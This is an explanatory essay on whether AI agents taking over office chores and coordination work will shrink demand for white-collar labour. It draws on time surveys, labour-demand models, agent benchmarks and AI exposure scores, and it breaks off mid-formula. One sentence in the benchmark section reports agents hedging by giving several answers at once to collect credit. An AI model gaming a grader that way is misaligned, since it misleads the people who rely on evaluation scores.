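# The automation of "shit work" and "glue work" and the demand for white-collar labour

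## The argument and the economics it rests on

Besides the work their job titles describe, such as analysis, legal advice or software development, office workers fill in forms, write status reports, sort email, arrange meetings and chase colleagues for answers. One argument about AI and employment is that if AI takes over enough of these chores, firms may need fewer office workers, even if no occupation disappears.

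*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 227 financial analysts, consultants and lawyers with about eleven years' experience on average. The 77 management consultants reported spending 43.5 per cent of their time on core activities, or about 17.5 hours of a forty-hour week (many consultants work longer). Meetings took another 7.5 hours, emails and other communications six, administration four, learning nearly three, and what the consultants called non-productive time a little over two. Across the three professions, the core share was 47 per cent.

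Such figures depend heavily on what counts as core. Some of those meetings are with clients, and advising clients is a consultant's core work. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports a mid-2024 survey of 484 Microsoft software developers that has the same problem. The developers spent about 12 per cent of the week on communication and meetings and about 11 per cent on coding. Debugging, system design and reviewing other people's code are also skilled engineering, and counting them as core nearly triples the core share. Only 8 per cent of the developers invited completed the survey, and both surveys rely on people's own estimates of their time. The surveys support the claim that non-core work is large, but they don't establish how large.

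### Five premises

The argument has no single author. Parts of it appear in labour economics, in software companies' announcements and in essays on management. Put together, they make a chain:

1. Low-value administration and coordination take a large share of white-collar time.
2. AI can do much of this work.
3. Employers turn the freed time into a smaller workforce, and not only into more or better output.
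4. The rest of the job still needs a person, so occupations shrink and do not vanish.
5. The shrinkage appears as fewer openings for each jobseeker.

"Shit work" is routine, low-status administration that needs little of the worker's expertise. "Glue work" is the coordination that keeps a team going but rarely earns anyone credit.

The consultants' week shows how the chain is supposed to work. Communications and administration together take up 24.8 per cent of their time. If AI did all of this work, three consultants would have the hours to do what four did before. The firm could then sell a third more consulting with the same staff, or sell the same amount with three-quarters of them. It could also shorten everyone's working hours, or use the time to produce longer slide decks. The argument predicts only one of these outcomes, and the technology does not determine which one occurs.

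The argument also depends on AI agents being able to do the chores but not the consulting. If they can't do the chores, little changes, and if they can do both, whole jobs are at risk and a theory about chores understates the effect. As for the last premise, a firm that wants to shrink can often do so by not replacing people who leave. Researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US think this is already visible in American white-collar employment. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, quote them as saying of the missing workers, "They're not being hired in the first place."

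In *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil (2026) sorts the wider dispute into three loose camps. The "alarmed", among them Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the economist Anton Korinek, expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour within roughly a decade. The "patient", such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect the change to take several decades or longer. The "excited", such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, think AI will create more work for people than it removes. Someone can accept the argument from chores without being alarmed in Tawil's sense, because the argument leaves the core of each job to a human. But the argument also assumes that new demand for human work won't make up for the hours saved, which contradicts the excited view.

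### Tasks, jobs and the demand for labour

Economists who study automation distinguish between tasks, jobs and occupations. A task is one unit of work, such as booking a room or reconciling an invoice. A job is the set of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. An occupation is a class of similar jobs, such as paralegal. The distinction matters because AI takes over individual tasks, while firms hire and dismiss people who each do many tasks. Automating a quarter of the tasks in each of four jobs does not eliminate a job until the firm divides the remaining tasks among fewer people.

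Most estimates of what AI could do start from O\*NET, a United States government database that lists the tasks of each occupation. Counting these tasks can mislead, since one may fill the morning and another may come up twice a year. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) therefore converts the lists into shares of working time, using O\*NET's data and a language model's inferences. The results are averages, and two people with the same job title may divide their days differently. Time matters more than the number of tasks for the argument about chores, because a firm can cut staff only if automation saves enough hours.

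Hours saved matter to employment through labour demand, the amount of labour that employers want to hire at a given wage. Economists call it a derived demand, because employers want workers for the sake of what customers will buy. Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture by the MIT labour economist David Autor, puts the point as a question: if we all stayed at home today, would anyone miss us? Autor's simple model of an economy answers it. Let $Y$ be total output, $L$ the number of workers, and $\alpha$ the share of tasks that still needs them. One more worker then adds

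$$\frac{\alpha Y}{L}$$

to output. Employers go on hiring until that amount has fallen to the wage $w$, which gives employment of $L = \alpha Y / w$.

When AI takes over office chores, the share $\alpha$ in this expression falls because people do less of the work, while output $Y$ rises because the work has become cheaper and customers buy more. If $\alpha$ falls by a quarter and the wage is unchanged, output must grow by a third to return employment to its original level. Whether it grows that much depends on how strongly customers respond to a lower price, which economists call the elasticity of demand. Tawil gives a case where they hardly respond. A shop replaces four cashiers with four self-checkout kiosks and one person to watch them. Output per worker rises but employment falls, because customers don't buy more groceries when the till changes.

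People often divide uses of AI into automation, where the machine does the work in a person's place, and assistance, where it helps a person do the work, but the two can be hard to tell apart. In a 2023 experiment described in Autor's lecture, the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations. Those with access to ChatGPT took 17 minutes on average, against 27 for the rest, and got better grades. A third of them handed in the program's first output unedited, and most of the others changed little. This comes close to automating the task, but it assists the person in their job, because they still have the job and now have ten minutes to spare.

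Autor distinguishes between technology that removes the expertise from a job and technology that removes the supporting tasks. Ride-hailing apps took the expertise out of driving a taxi, though the work still required a driver. Accounting software took over supporting tasks and left the expert work to accountants, a pattern Autor calls collaboration. This second pattern may well be better for an individual accountant, but it is also the one that the argument from chores describes. An employer can need fewer accountants because each has become more productive, even if none has lost any skill.

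### Routine work before and after language models

For about twenty years the standard account of what computers do to jobs came from a 2003 paper by Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. They called a task routine if a programmer could write down the rules for it, as with bookkeeping and filing in the office or repetitive assembly in the factory. Computers replaced people in these tasks. Non-routine tasks were harder to automate because people do them without being able to state how. Some were manual, such as cleaning a room or driving a lorry. Others were analytic or interactive, such as writing a legal brief, persuading a customer or managing a team. In this second group, computers made workers more productive and so more valuable. The account fitted the decades in which clerical work declined and professional work grew.

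In that paper, a task is "routine" if it can be done by following explicit rules, whether or not it is boring. Reading a vague email to work out who has to act on it is tedious, but nobody could write a complete set of rules for it. The same goes for reminding a senior colleague about a late document without giving offence. By the 2003 test, both are non-routine interactive tasks, which is one reason they survived several decades of office software.

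The test doesn't work for language models because they don't need the rules. They learn from enormous numbers of examples of people writing and replying to one another, and so pick up much of what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, which people have but can't fully put into words. In his lecture, Autor treats this as the difference between AI and traditional computing. AI also exposes different workers. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* reports that earlier technologies affected a mixture of manual and mental work, whereas AI mainly affects white-collar jobs. The research it describes projects lower demand for clerical, technical and managerial positions. This forecast is about the mix of jobs that remain and doesn't imply that the number of manual jobs will rise.

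### What an agent can do in an office

An AI agent is a language model connected to other software so that it can pursue a goal through many steps. It can open and search files, send messages, and choose its next step based on the results. A chatbot can draft a meeting invitation, but an agent can also check the calendars, find a slot, send the invitation and move any appointment that clashes.

By late 2026 the large software companies were offering agents for this sort of work. Microsoft says its Copilot Cowork agent can draft and send email, schedule meetings, resolve conflicts between them, and produce daily briefings and weekly digests. Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026) adds the examples of finance teams turning forecasts from several workbooks into a board memo and legal teams checking large numbers of agreements against the company's standard terms. Microsoft's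 *Introducing Autopilot, your personal and proactive agent* (2026), published three days later, describes an agent that keeps working in the cloud after its user has switched off the laptop. Google's competing agent works across Google's and Microsoft's office programs and the messaging service Slack. Only business customers in a private preview could use it when Sood (2026) reported on it in October in *Google just gave Gemini a new role to fill at work*.

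Those are sellers' descriptions. For a measurement there is the test that Vidgen and colleagues built around their survey. Bankers, consultants and lawyers acted out 33 projects, leaving behind the emails, chats, calendars and spreadsheets that a real project would, and then set 480 tasks that they expected to take a professional one to two hours. In January 2026 the best agent completed 24.0 per cent of them at the first attempt. By mid-November the leaderboard in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* had Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 84.2 per cent. (Mercor, the company behind the test, also sells data for training AI.)

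The two scores are not strictly comparable. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes a September revision that cut the test to 240 tasks and made them clearer, which raised scores overall. The revision also stopped rewarding agents that hedged by giving several answers at once. But the top score on the revised test in September was 68.6 per cent, so most of a sixteen-point gain came in about ten weeks.

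Consistency lagged behind. In September the most consistent model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 56.3 per cent of the tasks on all four of its attempts. In some failures, the project's messages or files showed how the firm wanted a calculation done, but an agent that found this information on one run did not look for it on the next. Two models searched the messages on only about 15 per cent of runs; another did so on 93 per cent. Inconsistency reduces the hours saved, because a manager who cannot tell which answers are wrong has to check them all. Tawil reports the same objection from the patient camp, who argue that an agent that is right 99 times in 100 may still leave 100 pieces of work to check.

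This test is also difficult to use in support of the argument because its tasks are mostly core work, the analysis that bankers and lawyers charge for, rather than expense claims or reminders. An agent that can build a valuation from a folder of messy files can probably also fill in the form that goes with it, so the scores lend some support to the premise that AI can do the chores. But they are at least as much evidence against the premise that the rest of the job still needs a person. Use in offices is well behind what the agents can do. Gallup found that in August 2026, 16 per cent of American employees used AI daily in their work, and 53 per cent used it at least a few times a year.

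### Two meanings of a "tight" labour market

People who make this argument sometimes conclude that AI will bring a "tighter" labour market for office workers, meaning that jobs will be hard to get. But in economics, a labour market is tight when employers have trouble finding staff, and slack when workers have trouble finding jobs. Gene Sperling, a former White House economic adviser whom Irwin and Brown quote, uses the word this way: "Tighter job markets give workers options."

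The usual measure of labour-market tightness is the number of vacancies, $V$, divided by the number of unemployed people, $U$. If there are 150 vacancies for every 100 unemployed people, the ratio is 1.5 and the market is tight. With 50 vacancies, the ratio is 0.5, which means there are two unemployed people for each vacancy.

The ratio can fall without a single layoff. If there are 100 vacancies and 100 unemployed people, and employers decide not to fill 20 of the posts that have come free, the ratio drops from 1 to 0.8. If 20 new graduates then start looking for work while the people who would have taken those posts are still searching, it drops to 0.67 (80 vacancies for 120 people). A national ratio can also mask what happens in one part of the market, since vacancies for nurses are of little use to an unemployed consultant. The ratio also leaves out people who have a job and want another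 one, though they compete for the same openings.

"Tight" and "slack" have the economists' meaning from here on. In those terms, the argument from chores predicts a slacker market for white-collar workers.

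## What counts as shit work and glue work

People use "shit work" and "glue work" loosely, for tasks as different as filing an expense claim and stopping two teams from writing incompatible software. An AI agent that can file the claim may not be able to help coordinate the teams.

### Glue work

The term "glue work" comes from software engineering. Reilly (2020), in *Optimizing the 'glue work' in your team*, uses it for the often "less-promotable" work that a team needs to succeed, such as onboarding junior engineers, updating the roadmap, talking to users, asking questions about design documents and noticing dropped tasks.

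The talk, better known as "Being Glue", follows an imaginary engineer whom software engineer Tanya Reilly put together from many true stories. The engineer writes guides for newcomers. She finds out that a neighbouring team understands the problem differently and gets both teams to agree on one design. When her team's star programmer gets stuck in a three-week email thread, she talks to the people involved and sorts out the confusion. He then writes thousands of lines of code and gets the credit. She gets glowing reviews for two years, but the company then turns her down for promotion on the grounds that she has made no real technical contribution, and suggests that she become a project manager. Reilly concedes that the engineer hasn't become any better at coding by then. She warns that such glue work pushes people into less technical roles and even out of the industry. Someone with the title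 of technical lead could do the same work and get credit for it.

Goedecke, in *Glue work considered harmful*, agrees that projects need this work but thinks companies withhold the reward on purpose. Their leaders want particular projects delivered, and an engineer who spends the week making everything run more smoothly is acting on a personal view of what the company needs. Goedecke estimates that large technology companies run at roughly 20 to 60 per cent efficiency, and says they choose to grow anyway because a bigger company produces more even if it wastes more. They gladly accept help from volunteers who lift one team to 80 or 90 per cent, but don't want to rely on them, since such people are rare and burn out. Goedecke advises engineers to do glue work only for the projects they are accountable for, whose success will be rewarded.

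One reply is that companies may fail to reward glue work because they can't see it. In the podcast *Glue Work with Denise Yu*, Yu says that the work definitely has value but that the value can be very difficult to measure. It is easier, for example, to credit someone for launching a feature than for preventing an outage. If measurement is the obstacle, the lack of reward is weak evidence of what the work is worth. The blog Locally Optimistic similarly distinguishes between work that is valuable and work that an organisation values, and makes managers responsible for closing the gap. Goedecke's advice also covers only glue work within a project that has an owner, and not the work between projects, which nobody owns and where duplicated effort can go unnoticed.

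The dispute affects how many hours AI could save. If Goedecke is right, firms do too little glue work and put up with the consequences. An agent that did more of it would improve projects but free little time, because people weren't doing that extra work before.

### Shit work, bullshit jobs and unpromotable tasks

Entering data, formatting slides and filing expense claims are shit work. Such tasks need little of the worker's expertise, whereas glue work can need a lot. Reilly's engineer noticed the clash between the two teams because she understood what each was trying to build.

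"Shit work" is easy to confuse with "bullshit jobs", a term from the anthropologist David Graeber. His 2013 essay, reprinted in the preface to *Bullshit Jobs* (Graeber, 2018), claimed that huge numbers of people, including corporate lawyers and public relations researchers, secretly believe their work does not need doing. Graeber contrasted these jobs with "shit jobs". Soffia, Wood and Burchell (2022), in *Alienation Is Not ‘Bullshit’*, explain that a shit job may be valuable to society but is badly rewarded, while a bullshit job has little social value and often pays well. Both terms describe whole jobs, whereas shit work is a kind of task that also occurs in useful, well-paid jobs, such as the forms a surgeon has to fill in.

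Graeber's essay has an example closer to the office chore. It imagines hell as a workshop of excellent cabinetmakers who discover that they have to spend much of their time frying fish. Only a few fish need frying, but everyone so resents the thought of colleagues dodging their share that the workshop fills up with badly cooked fish. In the terms used here, frying the few fish that people want is shit work, and frying the rest is bullshit, which the workshop could stop doing without buying a machine.

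Economists have a different category for unrewarding work, which is tasks that benefit the organisation but do little for the career of whoever does them. Such tasks, often called non-promotable, can be important and demanding. For the 2017 paper *Gender Differences in Accepting and Receiving Requests for Tasks with Low Promotability*, the economist Linda Babcock and three co-authors asked 48 academics at Carnegie Mellon University how an assistant professor should spend 50 spare hours to improve the chance of promotion. Nearly 90 per cent ranked research papers and conference talks above serving on the faculty senate or revising the curriculum, although a university needs people to do those jobs too. Promotability also depends on the person's job. Organising a team's trip away from the office does nothing for an engineer's promotion, but it is an event coordinator's core work.

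When everyone wants a task done but nobody wants to do it, someone has to give in and do it. At a large public university, the chair of the faculty senate emailed 3,271 academics to ask for committee volunteers. Seven per cent of the women volunteered, compared with 2.6 per cent of the men. Women made up about a quarter of the faculty but 37.5 per cent of the committee members.

Babcock and colleagues designed a game in which the task had no content, to rule out the possibility that women volunteer more because they like committees more. They put 150 students into anonymous groups of three and gave each group two minutes for someone to click a button. If nobody clicked, each player received \$1. If somebody did, that person received \$1.25 and the other two \$2 each. Players therefore earned more by volunteering than by letting the task fail, but earned the most when someone else volunteered.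 Over ten rounds with changing groups, someone clicked 84 per cent of the time, usually in the last two seconds. Women volunteered 3.4 times on average and men 2.3 times.

The difference disappeared when only men or only women were in the room. This suggests that it came from players' expectations of one another, with men holding back when they thought a woman might step in. In another version, an outsider chose one member of the group to ask. Outsiders asked women more often than men, and women were more likely to agree.

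The participants were mostly first- and second-year students playing for 75 cents, so the size of the gap may not carry over to offices. But the experiments give a reason to distrust averages. If low-promotability tasks fall mainly to some people, a survey average of four hours a week could come from an office where some spend eight hours on them and others none. An agent that took over the tasks would then free a lot of time in some jobs and hardly any in others.

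### Four meanings of "low-value"

Someone who calls a task low-value may mean that it carries little status, that people dislike it, that it is cheap to pay someone to do, or that little would be lost if nobody did it. Many tasks fit only one or two of these descriptions, though filing an expense claim might seem to fit all four.

Workers' desire to be rid of a task is a poor guide to whether their organisation could do without it. In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) had 202 American workers rate 171 computer-based tasks on a scale derived from Graeber's theory, with statements such as "The task feels pointless". Workers were keener for AI to take over tasks that felt more pointless, and a one-standard-deviation increase in the score was associated with a 0.39-point increase in desire for automation on a five-point scale. They also thought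 that such tasks needed less of their involvement, though this was their opinion and not a test of what AI could do.

The tasks that felt most pointless included processing loan applications and drafting legal documents, which are core work for loan officers and many lawyers. A nurse found recording patients' vital signs less meaningful than ordering and interpreting tests, but hospitals can't stop recording vital signs. Ghia and colleagues point out that a task may feel pointless and still serve compliance or accountability. Coordination often felt meaningful, as when teachers conferred with colleagues to plan lessons. A firm that automated the tasks its staff found pointless would therefore automate a good deal of core work and leave much of the glue work in place.

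*Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) lists the tasks that workers most want to hand over, which include both chores and major parts of their jobs. Tax preparers gave scheduling appointments with clients, a chore, an average of 5.00, the top of the scale. Payroll clerks gave 4.60 to correcting errors in people's pay, which is a large part of their job.

High-status work can be useless too. Goldberg's *Will A.I. Kill Meaningless Jobs?* describes Brad Wang, a software engineer who spent 15 months at Google on a project that senior people kept going even though they knew it would never launch. Writing code is expensive, prestigious and core to an engineer's job, but this code didn't need to be written. Price can also be a misleading guide to usefulness. Goldberg describes a writer, Kelly Eden, who drafted emails for the owner of a chocolate company at 50 cents a word, or \$100 for a 200-word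 email, until the owner switched to ChatGPT. The emails became far cheaper, but the owner presumably needed them as much as before.

In *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, Gans (2026) sets out a model in which firms have a reason to automate tasks that workers enjoy, as well as tasks they hate. The jobs in the model are O-ring jobs, in which a failure at one task spoils the value of the others. An employer who pays by the hour can set a minimum of paid time for each task, but can't stop workers from adding unpaid time to the tasks they like.

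Suppose an analyst loves designing charts and spends five hours a week on them when the employer wants two. In Gans's model, the extra three hours don't lower the wage bill compared with a contract that sets one price for the whole bundle of tasks, and they leave the employer with a different mix of work from the one it wanted. Automating the charts stops the analyst from overdoing them. Gans calls this reason to automate a "containment motive", and it adds to the usual ones, such as replacing labour. A sufficiently detailed salary contract that covers the whole bundle removes the problem, so the motive may be weaker for salaried office staff than for people paid by the hour. In the model, two jobs with the same payroll cost can also involve different amounts of working time, so hours that AI saves need not be hours that the firm was paying for.

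The companies that build the machines may have a similar bias. People accept less pay for work that means something to them. Gans (2026), in *Replaceable but Employed*, considers inventions that take the meaning out of a task. If people then want more money to do the task themselves, the developer can charge more for the machine. The developer can therefore profit more from automating the more meaningful and lower-paid of two tasks, even when the invention leaves society worse off. Both papers are theoretical, and how strong these motives are in real firms is an open question.

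### Five hard cases

Before handing over a task, a firm needs to know whether it could drop the task instead, and how much context and trust the task requires. Context is knowledge of the people, projects and history involved. Trust here means how far others must rely on whoever does the task.

| Task | Could it be left undone? | Context | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing an expense claim | Not while the rule exists | Very little | Little, since someone checks it |
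| Taking minutes | Often, if the meeting decided nothing | Enough to tell a decision from a remark | Some, since people may later dispute what they agreed |
| Chasing a late reply | Sometimes, since the reply may come anyway | Why it is late and how much it matters | A lot if the other person is senior or a client |
| Onboarding a newcomer | Not for long | A great deal, much of it unwritten | High |
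| Noticing that two teams are building the same thing | Yes, and for months nobody may realise | Both teams' plans | High, since one team has to stop |

The expense claim is the purest shit work of the five, but it exists so that the employer can check spending. An AI agent that fills it in from the receipts preserves that check. The employer could save the same time without AI by paying a fixed daily allowance and dropping the form.

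Taking minutes combines two kinds of work. Recording who said what is clerical, and transcription software can do it. Writing "we agreed to delay the launch" when half the room thinks otherwise is a judgement, and it can restart the argument. Onboarding also involves both kinds. Setting up accounts is shit work, while explaining whom to ask when the official process fails is glue work.

Sending a reminder takes seconds, but it is harder to know that the person has just come back from a funeral, or that a third message would annoy a client more than the delay is worth. Reminders also work partly because people don't want to let a colleague down, and they may find it easier to ignore an AI agent.

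"Little lost if left undone" is least reliable as a test when the work is spotting duplicated projects. If nobody notices the overlap, nobody complains at the time, and the loss appears months later as two half-finished systems. An agent that can read both teams' documents could be better at spotting the overlap than any one employee. But spotting it does not persuade a team to give up its project, and the agent's warning may even lead to a new meeting.

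### How much of the week it takes

A good test of the first premise would record how thousands of office workers spend their hours and separate the clerical parts of their tasks from the rest. Existing measurements fall well short of this. Time-use surveys, in which people keep a diary of their day, generally treat paid work as one block. Software logs can count the hours someone spends in email, but they don't separate time spent negotiating a contract from time spent asking where it is.

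Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, estimate how work divides among tasks from the O\*NET surveys, which ask workers whether a task is part of their job and, if so, how often they do it. Bouquet and Sheffi turn each answer into a number of times a year: "daily" becomes 260, for example, and "hourly or more" becomes 2,080. If $p_{k,r}$ is the proportion of workers in an occupation who do task $k$ with frequency $r$, and $w_r$ is the number of times a year for that frequency, then the expected number of times a year is

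$$\mu_k = \sum_r w_r \, p_{k,r}$$

and the task's share of the job is $\mu_k$ divided by the total for all the occupation's tasks.

O\*NET doesn't record how long tasks take, so a share based on task frequency is a share of working time only if every task takes equally long each time. This assumption matters a great deal for chores. Suppose a job has two tasks, clearing messages every hour and writing a report every day. By frequency, messages make up 89 per cent of the job. If clearing them takes five minutes and the report takes four hours, messages take up only 14 per cent of the time. Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that their method may underweight infrequent tasks that take a long time.

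On average, the three largest tasks account for about 31 per cent of an occupation's work, and the median occupation has 19 tasks. The other 16 would then average just over 4 per cent each, or less than two hours of a forty-hour week. Automating one small chore would free little time, so the argument holds only if AI takes over many of them at once. The estimates don't show how many of the small tasks are chores. Bouquet and Sheffi sort tasks into routine and non-routine, but routine mental work includes most of what a payroll clerk does as well as a manager's expense claims.

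That leaves surveys in which people estimate their own time, such as the one in which management consultants put communications and administration at about a quarter of their week. Many of the larger figures come from surveys of "work about work" published by companies that sell software for managing work. These companies have an interest in a high number, and they choose the categories. Graeber relied on a similar survey, the *State of Enterprise Work Report*, in which American office workers reported spending 46 per cent of their time in 2016 on email, administration, interruptions for non-essential tasks and wasteful meetings. Graeber classed all of this as bullshit, but Soffia and colleagues object that people who report answering email have not said that the email was pointless.

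Graeber combined this figure with two polls about whole jobs. In a 2015 YouGov poll, 37 per cent of British workers said their job did not make a meaningful contribution to the world, and in a Dutch poll 40 per cent said their job was not meaningful. Graeber told The Economist that we should assume people's assessments of their own jobs are largely correct. Soffia and colleagues reply that, even on that assumption, the British question sets a very high standard. Someone can doubt that they contribute to the world and still think they are useful to their customers or their town.

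Milder questions produce much lower numbers. In survey data from 37 countries for 2015, the economists Robert Dur and Max van Lent found that 8 per cent of workers disagreed that their job was useful to society. Goldberg cites the same study for the claim that a quarter of workers in rich countries see their jobs as potentially pointless, a figure that probably includes those who were unsure. Soffia and colleagues used European surveys that ask people how often they feel they are doing useful work. According to the University of Cambridge, the share who answered "rarely" or "never" fell from 7.8 per cent in 2005 to 4.8 per cent in 2015, whereas Graeber had said that useless jobs were increasing rapidly.

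These feelings are not concentrated in offices either. Dur and van Lent found them more often among machine operators, assemblers and cleaners, whose jobs give them little chance to use their skills or make decisions. Even in the YouGov poll, manual workers were more likely than managers and professionals to say that their job made no meaningful contribution. Soffia and colleagues suggest that people call their work useless when poor management or a lack of autonomy makes them feel disconnected from it, regardless of its value to others.

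A consultant can spend ten hours a week on email and administration and still think the job useful, so low numbers here are consistent with the premise that chores fill much of the office week. But they do count against a bolder claim, made by Graeber and taken up by some advocates of a shorter working week, that about half of all work could disappear without making any real difference. If most of the chores serve some purpose, a firm can't simply drop them, and it frees up the time they take only if an agent does them well enough.

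## How exposed administrative and coordination tasks are to AI

Economists usually judge whether AI can do a kind of work by measuring exposure, which is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, or that people already use it for. Clerical occupations rank high on most of these measures, which supports the premise that AI can do much of office shit work. There is much less evidence on glue work.

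### How to build an exposure score

To score an occupation's exposure to AI, researchers list its tasks, rate how much AI could help with each one, and add up the ratings. The task lists usually come from O\*NET and the addition is simple, so rating the tasks requires most of the judgement.

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, wrote a rubric that researchers still use. They asked whether a language model would at least halve the time a person needs for a task without making the result worse, and gave one of three ratings:

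- E0: the model saves little or no time, or lowers the quality.
- E1: the model alone, in a chat window, at least halves the time.
- E2: the model alone doesn't, but it would if somebody built extra software around it.

Let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be the shares of an occupation's tasks with those ratings, where the tasks O\*NET labels "core" count twice as much as the ones it labels "supplemental". The three scores are then

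$$\alpha = E_1, \qquad \beta = E_1 + 0.5\,E_2, \qquad \zeta = E_1 + E_2.$$

The measure $\alpha$ covers what a chatbot can do without extra software, and $\zeta$ is an upper limit that assumes all the extra software exists. Eloundou and colleagues preferred $\beta$, which gives half weight to tasks that need extra software (E2 tasks) because somebody still has to invest in it.

Human raters considering the models of early 2023 gave the average occupation scores of 0.14 on $\alpha$, 0.30 on $\beta$ and 0.46 on $\zeta$. By the $\beta$ measure, about 80 per cent of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 per cent in occupations with more than half exposed. Companies now sell much of the software that the raters had to imagine, including agents that read calendars and fill in forms, so these figures are dated, and $\zeta$ is probably a better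 guide than $\beta$ to the current exposure of office work.

A job can have a high exposure score and still need a person to do it. If AI halves the time needed for tasks that fill nine-tenths of the week, it frees 45 per cent of the hours, but someone still has to spend another 45 per cent on those tasks.

The ratings are also uncertain for the tasks most relevant here. Most of the human raters did not know which occupation an activity belonged to. GPT-4 also rated the tasks, and its ratings matched the humans' only about two-thirds of the time. Eloundou and colleagues noticed disagreements over meetings and negotiations, where AI would help only if several people changed their habits, and over tasks such as making reservations, which older software can already do. Meetings and negotiations make up a considerable part of glue work, and making reservations is typical shit work.

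*Generative AI and jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025), a study by the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, relied more on workers' own judgement. In its survey, 1,640 people gave 52,558 opinions on how far AI could automate 2,861 tasks from Poland's official list of occupations. A smaller group of international experts then discussed the scores over several rounds. The study's index sorts occupations into exposure levels by the average and spread of their tasks' scores, which range from 0 to 1. Occupations at the highest level have high scores on most of their tasks, with little variation, according to eTrade for all.

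Clerical jobs were among the most exposed in the index. About a quarter of the world's workers had some exposure, but only 3.3 per cent were in the highest category, according to a summary by Párraga Pérez (2025). Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond (2023) used GPT-4 to score tasks for the previous version of the index. In that version, clerical work was the most exposed group, with 24 per cent of its tasks highly exposed and another 58 per cent moderately exposed.

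### Two jobs scored by hand

The example below uses the rubric to rate six tasks of an executive assistant and six of a project manager. The hours are invented, and another rater could defend different ratings. The last column shows whether an agent could finish the task from files and systems it can already open, without waiting for anyone's answer, which is a stricter test than Eloundou and colleagues used.

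| Job | Task | Hours a week | Rating | Finished from records alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive assistant | Answer routine emails | 8 | E1 | Yes |
| | Write minutes from a transcript | 4 | E1 | Yes |
| | File the director's expense claims | 2 | E2 | Yes |
| | Book travel | 4 | E2 | Yes |
| | Arrange meetings | 12 | E2 | No |
| | Decide who gets the director's time | 10 | E0 | No |
| Project manager | Draft a plan from a written brief | 4 | E1 | Yes |
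| | Write status reports | 4 | E1 | No |
| | Update the task tracker | 6 | E2 | No |
| | Chase overdue work | 8 | E2 | No |
| | Settle which team's work comes first | 10 | E0 | No |
| | Agree changes with the client | 8 | E0 | No |

The assistant has two E1 tasks and three E2 tasks. If all six tasks count equally, $\beta$ is $(2 + 0.5 \times 3)/6$, or 0.58. The other scores follow in the same way:

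| Rubric | Executive assistant | Project manager |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$, tasks counted equally | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| $\beta$, tasks counted equally | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| $\zeta$, tasks counted equally | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| $\beta$, weighted by hours | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Finished from records alone, weighted by hours | 0.45 | 0.10 |

The assistant's and project manager's jobs are equally exposed on $\alpha$, but the assistant's is more than four times as exposed on the strictest rubric.

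The status report accounts for part of the gap. A model can write one in seconds once it has the facts, so E1 is a reasonable rating. But if the project manager spends three of the four hours finding out from colleagues what has happened, faster writing saves an hour at most, and the task doesn't meet even the original test of halving the time. A rater who sees only "write status reports" can't know how those hours are divided.

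The E2 rating for chasing overdue work is just as uncertain, because it rests on the assumption that people respond to a software reminder as they would to a colleague's. Rating the task E0 instead lowers the project manager's hour-weighted $\beta$ from 0.38 to 0.28.

The example also shows why exposure scores are hard to apply to chores. Arranging meetings is core work for the assistant but a chore for a lawyer or an engineer. O\*NET's lists mostly describe the tasks that distinguish one occupation from another, so expense claims barely feature in a lawyer's score, and tasks labelled supplemental get half weight. The scores of clerks and secretaries are therefore the best available proxy for the clerical part of other jobs, though an imperfect one, because a secretary who files forty expense claims a month does it differently from a lawyer who files one.

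### What people already use AI for

A rater's opinion of what AI could do may be wrong, and even if it is right, firms may not act on it. Newer measures therefore start from records of use. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, defined "observed exposure" for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They took the tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as feasible and checked which of them appeared often enough in work-related use of Claude. In outline, the score is

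$$\sum_k t_k \, c_k \, v_k$$

where $t_k$ is the share of working time that task $k$ takes. The term $c_k$ is 1 if the task is feasible and people use Claude for it often enough, and 0 otherwise. The weight $v_k$ is 1 if Claude does the task in a fully automated way and one half if it assists a person.

Language models could in theory speed up 90 per cent of the tasks in office and administrative support, and 94 per cent in computer and mathematical occupations. Observed exposure in the computer group was only 33 per cent. Computer programmers were the most exposed single occupation, at 75 per cent, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers, whose job is mostly shit work, were also in the top ten, at 67 per cent. HR Dive lists office and administrative support among the four most exposed groups, along with computing, business and finance, and sales.

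Managers and lawyers were not in those four groups, although AI could theoretically do most of the tasks in management and law too (Fortune, 2026). Theoretical scores alone give little reason to expect AI to take over the chores and leave the core professional work to people. The difference is in what people use AI for, which can change quickly.

Observed exposure can understate AI use because it covers only Claude. If a firm uses Microsoft's agent to schedule meetings, that use isn't counted. The measure can also overstate AI use, because a task counts once enough people use Claude for it, even if most of the occupation still does it by hand. So the 67 per cent figure for data entry keyers doesn't mean that AI does two-thirds of the world's data entry.

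Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, studied about 200,000 conversations that Americans had with Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot between January and September 2024. They used a language model to match each conversation to O\*NET's 332 "intermediate work activities", which are broader than tasks and common to many occupations. They matched the user's goal and the AI's action separately. If a clerk asks how to repair a spreadsheet, the clerk's goal is to repair it and the AI's action is to explain. The score of occupation $i$ is

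$$a_i = \sum_j \mathbf{1}[f_j \geq 0.0005]\; c_j \, s_j \, w_{ij}.$$

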